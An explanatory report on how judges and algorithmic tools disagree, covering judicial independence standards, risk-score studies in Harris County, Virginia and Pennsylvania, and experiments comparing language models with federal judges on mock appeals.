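# When a judge and an algorithm disagree: judicial independence and accountability for decisions made with algorithmic support

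## Judges, decision tools and the ways they can disagree

Judicial independence is the freedom of a judge to decide a case on the law and the evidence, without improper pressure. *AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas, 2026) traces the principle to the English Act of Settlement of 1701 and Montesquieu's 1748 argument for separating the powers of the state. Courts in a number of countries now give judges software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, finds similar past cases, or drafts the ruling. The judge still has the legal authority to decide, but judge and tool often weigh different factors and reach different answers. Someone then has to settle which answer prevails, what the judge must explain, and who is responsible if the result is wrong.

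### What independence protects

*Judges* (2010), a Council of Europe recommendation to its then 47 member states, sets out the principle of judicial independence in detail. It states that the purpose of independence is to guarantee everyone a fair trial on legal grounds only, and expressly denies that independence is a privilege of judges.

External independence is a judge's freedom from pressure by people outside the courts, such as ministers, members of parliament, the parties, the press and, where software is involved, its suppliers. Internal independence is freedom from pressure by other judges and by court management. The 2010 text extended the older European standard to cover internal independence. A court president may not tell a judge how to decide an individual case. A higher court may do so only through its own case law and its judgments on appeals or preliminary questions.

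Courts can still coordinate how judges work. A court president may call meetings at which judges compare how they read a statute. Courts may also adopt guides and benchmark books, provided that the judges who will use them, or their representatives, validate them first. Management may hold judges to account for managerial work, but never for adjudication. A tool that recommends an outcome is close to the limit of permissible coordination. It is a guide if judges can depart from it freely, but becomes more like an instruction if doing so disadvantages them in any way.

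*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, relays two worries from the UN Secretary-General. Governments and private companies can influence judges through the way they design, train and deploy a tool, and judges may face reprisals for deviating from its recommendations. Justice B. V. Nagarathna of the Supreme Court of India went further in an April 2026 speech, arguing that independence must now include freedom from "algorithmic influence", according to Rediff's *Why Judicial Independence Must Evolve In The Age Of AI* (2026). This stretches the concept, because the classical threats all involve a person who pressures the judge, while she had in mind a gradual and possibly unintended effect on how judges process information. Psychologists describe a related effect, automation bias, in which people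 accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have changed their decision.

Independence comes with a duty to give reasons. According to the Council of Europe, reasons let people see that the judge applied the law and let the parties decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. Judges may omit reasons for adjournments and other minor or uncontested matters. They don't have to justify their decisions beyond the judgment. Unless they acted with malice or gross negligence, they face no civil or disciplinary liability for how they read the law or weighed the evidence, and a reversal on appeal doesn't make them personally accountable. For ordinary mistakes, then, judges are held accountable mainly through their written reasons and the appeal.

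Satterthwaite cites a warning from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, that judges who get used to accepting a system's results may end up explaining why they didn't follow the system instead of why they reached their decision. If judges have to explain only their departures, agreeing with the system takes less work, which gives busy judges an incentive to agree.

Popotas proposes that judges treat a tool's output like expert testimony, to accept or reject on reasoned analysis. The comparison is useful but limited, because lawyers cannot cross-examine a tool as they can an expert. As Satterthwaite points out, a judge cannot easily look inside a closed system to find out whether flawed data shaped its answer, and redoing the work by hand would use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

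### What the tools do

Risk scores are the kind of decision tool that researchers have studied most. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, to be reconvicted or to miss a court date. Most are simpler than the label "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on criminal risk assessment, describes how the common ones work. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers. The supplier of COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi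 could identify only one deployed system that uses more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

These scores are only modestly informative, so a judge who disagrees with one is disagreeing with a prediction that is often wrong. Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

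A score becomes a recommendation once somebody attaches an action to it, such as release without money bail for defendants who score below a certain number. That step adds a value judgment to the prediction.

Similar-case systems search past judgments for ones that resemble the case at hand. Their output describes what other judges did and contains no forecast about the defendant. Judges also use language models, programs that generate text in reply to a request, for research, summaries of evidence and first drafts. In these uses, it is hard to tell assistance from interference. Satterthwaite gives the example of a summary that plays down part of the evidence, which may lead the judge to disregard that part. A judge can see a risk score and reject it, but may never learn that there was anything to disagree about in a summary. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44% of people working in judicial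 systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines.

### Two predictions and one decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out a small model that separates the things a judge and a risk score can differ about. Call the outcome Y: a rearrest, a new conviction, a missed court date. The tool predicts Y from recorded facts X, such as age, current charge and criminal history. The judge has X as well, but also has U, facts relevant to the case that no database holds. Their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. This text calls U private information. The judge's prediction also absorbs noise, written ε: cues that stand out but mean little, such as the defendant's demeanour, or the judge's own fatigue. In symbols:

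tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here f and g are the rules that the tool and the judge, respectively, use to turn information into a prediction. The judge then always makes the decision D, which may rest on both predictions and on aims that are not part of any prediction, such as retribution for a grave crime or deterring others.

A judge and a tool can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, because they work from different facts. A judge's decision also doesn't reveal the prediction behind it. A judge who sends someone to prison may think that the person is unlikely to reoffend but that the crime is too serious for a lighter sentence. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, and it complicates every attempt to use judges' decisions as evidence of how well they predict.

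The distinction between private information (U) and noise (ε) is less clear than the notation makes it appear. Remorse counts as information in this scheme and demeanour counts as noise, but a judge reads both from the defendant's face. A judge swayed by noise will probably believe they were responding to private information.

### Five kinds of disagreement

The parts of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model suggest a way to sort disagreements by cause. The classification is this report's own, though it uses their symbols.

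1. Wrong input data. The X in the computer does not match the facts: a conviction is missing, or belongs to someone else. Once a clerk corrects the record and reruns the tool, the dispute may simply vanish.
2. Private information. The record is accurate as far as it goes, but the judge knows something more. The judge can write it down, and a reviewing court can ask whether it really bears on the risk.
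3. A different aim. Judge and tool agree about the risk, and the judge imposes more or less than the tool recommends because of the gravity of the offence. A better prediction would not remove this disagreement.
4. A different threshold. Judge and tool accept the same prediction and pursue the same aim, but they differ over how much risk is enough to justify detention.
5. A different reading of the law. The judge holds that a statute rules out a factor which the tool counts, or that a precedent which the system classes as similar differs on a point that matters legally. The model has no symbol for this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores as their focus partly because events can confirm or refute a forecast of rearrest, while the legal correctness of an opinion is far harder to measure.

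The list covers reasons that a judge could state in a judgment, so it leaves out noise. It also leaves out cases where the judge and the tool have the same facts but weight them differently (g against f). Only data on outcomes can show which of them predicts better in those cases, and studies of bail suggest that some judges predict better than the score and others predict worse.

Who may properly intervene depends on the kind of disagreement. Court staff who correct a defendant's date of birth do not interfere with the judge's independence. A legislature may set an aim or a threshold by statute, since judges are subject to the law. A supplier or court manager who sets the threshold in the software makes the same choice for the judge, but without the authority of a statute.

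### The same prediction, opposite decisions

A disagreement about thresholds is easy to mistake for a disagreement about facts. Suppose a judge must either release or detain someone before trial, and let p be the probability that this person would offend if released. The judge can err by detaining someone who would not have offended, which does harm a, or by releasing someone who goes on to offend, which does harm b. Assume that correct decisions do no harm.

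If the judge releases, the expected cost is p × b. If the judge detains, it is (1 − p) × a. Detention is the less costly choice when

p × b > (1 − p) × a

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (a + b) > a, and so detention starts at

threshold = a / (a + b)

or, in words, the cost of wrongful detention divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongful release. Only the ratio between the two costs matters.

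Suppose one judge considers wrongly releasing someone twice as bad as wrongly detaining someone, so a = 1, b = 2 and the threshold is 1/3. A second judge considers the two mistakes equally bad, which gives a threshold of 1/2. Both see a defendant with a predicted risk of 40%, and both accept that prediction. For the first judge, the expected harm is 0.8 for release and 0.6 for detention, so the judge detains. For the second, it is 0.4 for release and 0.6 for detention, so the judge releases. In general, a judge will detain this defendant if they consider wrongful release more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongful detention, and release the defendant if they put the ratio lower.

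Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read political differences among judges in much this way. Stricter judges accept more needless detention to miss fewer future offenders, and lenient judges accept the reverse. This is a preference between errors and need not involve faulty reasoning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about tools. A predictive model outputs a probability, and someone has to decide whether "high risk" begins at 20%, 35% or 45%, a choice they call normative rather than empirical. Under the formula, if a high-risk label leads to detention and starts at 20%, whoever set that threshold has in effect treated wrongful release as four times as bad as wrongful detention, though few judges will find this stated in the tool's manual.

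The calculation also works only if p is a true probability. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the people it rates at 40% go on to offend. The AUC does not measure calibration, since a tool can rank people well and still give every one of them too high a probability. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration. If people with a 40% score actually offend 30% of the time, even the judge with the threshold of 1/3 should release them, and a disagreement that seemed to be about values would be due to an error in the score.

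### Bail rulings in Harris County

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often and why judges' decisions depart from what the recorded facts would predict, using misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They fitted simple formulas to each magistrate's past rulings and looked for rulings the formulas could not reproduce. They did not test a tool that advises judges, but the formulas can stand in here for a tool that has only the recorded facts.

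Until a 2019 court settlement, magistrates in the county mostly set bail from a schedule that started at $500 and rose in steps of $500, in hearings that typically lasted a minute or two. Since then, most people arrested for misdemeanours have been released without a hearing. Six categories still go before a magistrate, including domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and new charges against people already on pretrial release. The magistrate can grant a personal bond, under which the defendant promises to return and pays nothing up front, or require a secured bond, which must be paid before release. To require a secured bond, the magistrate must find "clear and convincing" evidence of a flight risk or a threat to public safety, and must give reasons orally or in writing. A judge of the county's criminal courts may review the ruling on the next business day. Because the standard sets no numerical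 threshold for either risk, each magistrate decides how much risk is enough.

The data covered 22,361 cases between 2020 and early 2025, and the 21 magistrates who heard them refused a personal bond in 82.5%. The formulas were small decision trees, which predict a ruling from a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger or has more than one earlier warrant. Many trees can fit one magistrate's record about equally well, so the researchers collected all those that came within about 1% of the best one. They counted a ruling as unexplained only if all of these trees predicted it wrongly. About 18% of rulings, or roughly 4,000, were unexplained, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2% to 33%.

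Manchanda and colleagues then read the hearing records for 100 of the unexplained cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were errors on forms. In one, the data showed a personal bond although the magistrate's comments argued against it, and the form had several boxes ticked. In other cases, the magistrate knew of charges or custody outside the county. One defendant had missed court because he was locked up elsewhere. The rest depended on details from the hearing that the data lacked. In two family assault cases with the same class of charge, the magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and refused one to a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child.

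In the terms used above, these are cases of wrong data and private information, which overlap. A pending charge in another county makes the recorded criminal history wrong, and until someone corrects the record, the magistrate's knowledge of the charge is private information. The form errors are slightly different because some of them misstate the ruling itself and so record a disagreement that never took place.

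Finding explanations in 100 out of 100 cases proves less than it seems to, because they came largely from the magistrates' own notes, and a magistrate who acted on a hunch or a prejudice would also have written down a respectable reason. The indicator for African American defendants ranked among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This does not establish that race influenced any ruling, since the indicator may stand in for other factors, but nobody would expect a magistrate to record race as a reason in the notes.

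The researchers then set aside the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, one small tree matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings. This figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the hardest cases. Even so, most magistrates seem to follow something close to a rule of their own.

Magistrates do not follow the same rule. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, two rulings by the same magistrate agreed 76% of the time, while rulings by two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers describe the lower figure as close to random guessing, which assumes that chance agreement is 50%. But if two magistrates ruled at random and each refused a personal bond 82.5% of the time, they would agree in about 71% of cases (0.825² + 0.175²), so the right benchmark depends on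 the mix of rulings in the matched pairs. The gap between 76% and 55% is the more reliable finding. Part of it could arise because some magistrates grant personal bonds more readily than others, which may be a difference of threshold. Part may come from the caseload, because the researchers found that immigration holds, poverty and certain offences were unevenly spread across magistrates, and "similar" cases match only on what the database records.

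The trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of the cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger. One magistrate may regard youth as a sign of higher risk while the other does not. Or both may see the same risk, but one thinks jail does more harm to a 20-year-old. The rulings are consistent with either explanation, and only the magistrates' reasons could show which is correct. Harris County requires those reasons for a secured bond but not for a personal one, so the file is likely to contain the least explanation when a magistrate chose to release the defendant.

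## Virginia and Pennsylvania: sentencing judges who set risk scores aside

From July 2002, judges across Virginia had a real tool, unlike the formulas fitted to Harris County's magistrates, which only stood in for one. It was a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and judges followed its recommendation less than half the time. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured what the score changed and found that the defendant's age was the clearest reason judges departed from it.

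### How Virginia's tool worked

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. It assigned a new state body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to select them by risk. The commission analysed 1,500 past cases and built a points-based score to predict whether someone would be reconvicted of a felony within three years of returning to the community. The points depended on the type of offence, any additional offences, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier time in custody. The commission then set the threshold so that 25% of defendants scored below it.

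The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended custody. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheets. If the score fell below the threshold, they ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. For a defendant facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, the alternative was probation or a shorter stay in jail. For a defendant facing jail, it was probation or another sentence without custody. Judges could turn the pages to find the score itself, but it only ranked defendants against each other, so they had no probability to use in weighing the harm of wrongful release against that of wrongful detention.

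Judges were free to ignore the tool's recommendation to divert. Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, though a judge who sentences outside the recommended range must give a written justification. A low risk score widened that range to include diversion but kept the ordinary jail or prison sentence within it, so a judge could reject the recommendation without giving a written reason. A judge who wanted to divert someone above the threshold would normally have had to give one. The state's General Assembly appoints judges and decides every eight years whether to reappoint them, and in 2009 compliance with the guidelines became a formal part of that review. Any pressure this created did not push judges towards accepting a recommendation to divert, because either sentence complied with the guidelines.

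Virginia used this version until 2013, then replaced it with one that left out employment and marital status. Judges still received recommendations for low-risk defendants in 2017, the last year in Stevenson and Doleac's figures.

### What the score changed

Stevenson and Doleac used the commission's records of felony sentences, matched to court files for race and gender. They first compared defendants who scored just below the threshold with those just above it. The two groups were alike in age, record and offence, so any jump in sentences at the threshold should come from the ticked box. Defendants just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The box clearly influenced somebody, but not always the judge, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor had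 negotiated and the judge only approved.

To find the overall effect, they compared eligible defendants before and after the tool was introduced, using ineligible defendants over the same period to account for general trends in sentencing. Courts diverted only 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. On average, eligible defendants were no less likely to be locked up than before, and their sentences were no shorter. But sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth, even though the tool never recommended a harsher sentence for anyone in this group. Judges and prosecutors seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a warning.

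There is no sign that moving custody from low scorers to high scorers reduced crime, although it ought to have. The 2019 paper found that reconvictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which accompanies the later journal article, puts the rise at 0.8 points with a standard error of about 0.5. The true effect could therefore be zero, but a fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

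One possible reason is that the score gave judges little information. Its AUC was 0.579, against 0.64 to 0.73 for the pretrial tools mentioned earlier. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this mainly to the defendants being similar: all had committed low-level nonviolent offences, which made them hard to rank. Their own model, which used many more recorded facts and a more flexible method, reached only 0.591.

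The effect also faded. The jump in sentences at the threshold was largest in the tool's first two years, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Courts diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but 35–40% in the later ones. Judges may have paid more attention to the score at first because of training and novelty, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge told interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics". Virginia is not unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that overrides are common and that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

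Virginia's separate tool for sex offences could only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction in 2001. The 2019 paper suggests that low scores helped judges defend lenient sentences. Several judges told the researchers that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have, and a judge can point to a low score as a second opinion when the public is angry. The data cannot confirm that explanation. If it is right, a score can protect a judge from outside pressure as well as add to it. The tool was still in use in 2019.

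### Age: more risk, less blame

Virginia's tool added 13 points for being under 30, but only 9 for five or more earlier terms in adult custody. Suppose two people commit the same larceny and have the same record, job and marital status, but one is 20 and the other is old enough that age adds no points. If the older defendant scored 5 points below the threshold, the 20-year-old would score 8 points above it. The tool would recommend diversion only for the older defendant, and the 20-year-old would face the ordinary jail or prison sentence.

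A judge who sentences by blame rather than risk would give the 20-year-old the lighter sentence, even while accepting every number on the worksheet. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as more impulsive, more easily swayed by friends and still developing. This disagreement belongs to the category described earlier in which the judge has a different aim. A more accurate score might increase the conflict, since age is among the strongest predictors of offending.

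Virginia's judges were more lenient with young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid custody. This held both below the threshold, where courts diverted 44% of all defendants, and above it, where they diverted 16%. In the appendix's comparison within each judge's cases, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

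After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of custody still rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by about 12%. To see how much judges had softened the effect, Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance. In the simulation, every defendant below the threshold received a sentence without custody, and everyone above it received the sentence predicted by their score and recommended sentence, regardless of age or race. The gap in custody between young and old then widened by 15 percentage points, almost four times as much as in reality.

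That number depends on what "full compliance" means. The later appendix reports results for four versions, some of which send low scorers to jail for 12 months where the guidelines had called for prison. The gap widens by 8 to 16 points. These figures measure the young relative to older defendants, who gain more from automatic diversion because they more often score below the threshold, which partly explains the gap. Average sentences become shorter in all four versions, and the incarceration rate falls by 7 to 19 percentage points in three of them. The abstract of the journal article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describes a trade-off in which strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

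Has a judge who spares the 20-year-old made a mistake? It depends on the judge's reason.

A judge who thinks young people are less likely to reoffend is wrong about the group, but may have private information about this defendant. If the judge instead thinks this defendant is less to blame, a forecast can't show that the judge is wrong, and the question is whether the law allows blame to count. Stevenson and Doleac note that every American state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and that several, including Florida, Georgia and New Jersey, provide for more lenient treatment of some young adults. Virginia's guidelines were voluntary, so judges there could also treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who did so and explained why was applying the law, even if the result worked against a reform based on risk.

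A judge might also spare the 20-year-old prison in the belief that it would make him more likely to offend. That is a prediction that evidence can count against. Near the threshold, custody reduced new felony charges over the following seven years. The estimates for defendants under 23 also showed a reduction but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

Stevenson and Doleac think blame is the most likely explanation, mainly because the legal tradition is so old. To check whether judges were also correcting the score's forecasts, they built a second risk score. It did not help predict who received a more lenient sentence than the tool implied. But the second score also used recorded facts, so it could not reflect what a judge learned by watching and questioning the defendant.

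Sympathy for the young also explains only part of what happened. The tool recommended diversion only for low scorers, a group in which young people are underrepresented. Such sympathy can't explain why a judge would reject that recommendation and send a 45-year-old to jail. The judge may consider the offence too serious for probation, or have nowhere suitable to send the defendant. Research cited by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that judges divert more low-risk people in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

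### Longer sentences for Black defendants with the same score

Judges' freedom to set risk scores aside helped young defendants, but in the appendix analysis, Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same score, after adjustment for age, gender, employment and marriage. Much of the gap reflects differences in charges and criminal records, and it shrinks to about 15% among people with the same guideline recommendation. Comparing only defendants before the same judge reduces it to about 12%, so severe judges in places where more Black defendants live do not fully explain the gap.

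Stevenson and Doleac then added their own risk score, which included race as a predictor. If judges were responding to a real difference in reoffending that the official score missed, the gap should have shrunk, but it stayed at about 12%.

These results make several innocent explanations less likely, but they do not establish a motive. Judges may have acted on prejudice, consciously or not. Prosecutors may have offered Black defendants worse plea deals, which judges then approved. Some cases may have differed in ways the worksheets did not record. Adjusting for criminal record can also hide unfairness, because a longer record may partly reflect heavier policing, and the adjustment treats that part of the difference as legitimate.

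The evidence that judges were lenient to the young comes from the same regression, which cannot show their motive there either. But the law accepts youth as a reason for a lighter sentence and does not accept race as a reason for a heavier one. An average gap of 12% gives a court system good reason to investigate, although it doesn't show why a particular judge imposed a particular sentence. The case files would be of limited help. In the 2019 analysis, the racial difference in diversion was statistically clear only among defendants above the threshold, where Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to avoid custody. A judge who spared a white defendant in that group would normally have explained the departure in writing, but one who sent a comparable Black defendant to prison followed the guidelines and had no departure to explain.

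The gap also does not show that the tool made matters worse. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities after its introduction, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. However, among the judges whose sentences jumped most at the threshold, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. The researchers call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond more to the score may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

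### Pennsylvania's unread label

Pennsylvania's judges used their risk tool even less than Virginia's did. In 2010 the state legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. The commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile, and removed the most disputed features. Courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020.

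Pennsylvania's instrument assigns 0 to 18 points and predicts reconviction within three years. Defendants under 21 receive 5 points for their age and those over 49 receive none, so it contains the same conflict between risk and blame as Virginia's score. The judge cannot see this conflict because the form shows no score. It prints "Additional Information" for defendants with either a low or a high score, and "NA" for everyone in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report from the probation department, but the judge is not told whether the defendant's score was low or high.

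For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the instrument, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges consulted the instrument regularly, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes the low use more striking. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

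Most often, the judges told Pruss that the label was useless to them because they already had habits, such as ordering a report after every trial, only in serious cases, or almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, since in many counties a judge can learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail eight more weeks only because a computer program had suggested it.

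Many interviewees knew very little about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where the label appeared on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that such a tool was in use in the county. The commission had planned six months of training, but staff said the pandemic had derailed its information campaign.

The judges usually raised objections of principle later in the conversation. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or the value of experience. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Yet most said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more data at sentencing, including evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. Even the four who actively supported risk assessment were not persuaded, and some preferred a more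 detailed instrument that their county already used.

Pruss concludes that the organisation of the courts explains the non-use better than distrust of algorithms does. She also argues that states should abandon risk instruments because they use scarce resources and have shown no benefit. Her interviews support the first conclusion well, but they support the second less strongly because years of compromise had left Pennsylvania with a tool that did not show judges its prediction. Judges might respond differently to one that did. The Virginia results give the second conclusion some support, since judges there could see the score and its influence still faded. Pennsylvania's instrument was in force when Pruss published in 2023, but her paper is too old to establish whether courts still use it.

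### Whether ignoring a tool is a judgment

A judge exercises judgment by reading the label, deciding that a report would only prolong a low-risk defendant's time in jail, and declining to order one. So does a judge who concludes after several cases that the reports add nothing, although that judge has adopted a general rule and should notice when a case falls outside it. A judge who did not know the instrument existed may still have weighed the case carefully and reached a sound sentence, but did not decide to set its advice aside.

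Judicial independence protects the freedom to reject a recommendation, but it is harder to see why it would protect a judge who never looks at something the legislature wanted courts to consider, since judges are bound by statute. Much of the blame in Pennsylvania, though, belongs to the commission, which designed a label that few judges understood and failed to explain it to them.

The file does not distinguish between these judges, because it shows only that no report was ordered. Requiring reasons for every departure would show how they differ, but it would also make agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing, which is the danger UNESCO warned about. A lighter rule would require judges to record only that they had read the recommendation. Appeal courts would then know whether a judge had considered the tool, and judges who disagreed with it would not have to write more than those who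 agreed.

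## A language model and federal judges decide the same appeal

The tools in Virginia and Pennsylvania predicted reoffending, so later convictions could show how often they were wrong. A language model can be used to recommend a ruling on a point of law, but no later event shows whether the judge or the model was right. Researchers have studied such disagreements by giving models mock cases that American federal judges had already decided.

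### The judges and the war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran the first of these experiments several years before ChatGPT. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, they gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court for war crimes. The case was real, with minor changes, and the briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. Their early outline, *Experimental Investigation of Legal Reasoning and Judicial Decision-making*, describes the legal system as accessible but unknown to the judges.

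The experiment had a factorial design, which means that it varied two things independently. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a precedent either supported the lower court's decision or pointed against it. That makes four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one. Let A, B, C and D stand for the share of judges who upheld the decision in each version:

| | Precedent supports the decision | Precedent points against it |
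| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic defendant | A | B |
| Unsympathetic defendant | C | D |

effect of sympathy = (C + D)/2 − (A + B)/2

effect of precedent = (A + C)/2 − (B + D)/2

The researchers deliberately used a weak precedent and gave the defendants characteristics that the law treats as irrelevant. Law professors surveyed expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, presumably meaning percentage points. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

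The sample was small. Spamann and Klöhn reported 32 judges in their working paper and 31 in a later article, so there were about eight judges for each version and 16 on each side of a comparison. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval around a 45-point gap runs from about 14 to 76 points, and a study this size would miss a real effect of precedent as large as 30 points more than half the time. So the defendant almost certainly made a difference, but the data can't show that the judges ignored the precedent.

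Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students' decisions were associated with precedent but not with sympathy. They also looked at the documents in a different pattern and gave different reasons.

### GPT-4o rules like a law student

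In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not. According to a press report, Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its rulings and the students did in 85% of theirs. If GPT-4o's rate was the same whether precedent favored upholding or overturning the decision, it upheld over 90% of decisions in the first case and under 10% in the second, a difference of more than 80 percentage points.

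Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but described them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call this behaviour formalist, meaning that the decision follows from rules and precedents alone.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) is a summary of the paper. Another language model, Claude, drafted it, and the researchers lightly edited it before publishing. The summary suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The experiment can't support that claim, because a different prompt might have worked. Results from other models also count against it.

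### Newer models and a car accident

In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested newer models on a different case. The case came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a dispute over a car accident.

Each judge had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a more flexible standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, according to the French-language report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*.

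A Czech trade magazine's report, Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, lists how often each model, and the judges, reached the answer that the researchers had classed as legally correct:

| Who decided | Correct under the researchers' definition |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
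| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

In April 2026, Posner lectured on both experiments. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the pattern from the war crimes appeal held in the later work. The best models did again follow the law and ignore sympathy, but the pattern did not hold for the judges, because Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected them either.

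The weaker models' scores also make "formalist" a doubtful description of language models in general. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, matched the formal answer only half the time. GPT-5 may seem formalist partly because it is better at applying a rule. The GPT-4o result is therefore best treated as a past finding about one model on one case. The evidence on its successors comes from a more technical question.

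### Mistakes or discretion

These results could mean that the models followed the law and the judges strayed from it. Posner and Saran favour the view that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because an experienced judge knows when a strict rule would produce a bad decision. Claude's draft summary suggested that a formalist model could be valuable where rules should be applied strictly. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

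The two experiments support different answers. In the war crimes appeal, the precedent was weak, so a judge who declined to follow it did not necessarily make a legal error. But the judges' decisions also varied with legally irrelevant characteristics, and the judges never defended this in their written reasons. A judge may openly consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but it is much harder to justify letting a defendant's likeability affect the answer to a legal question on appeal.

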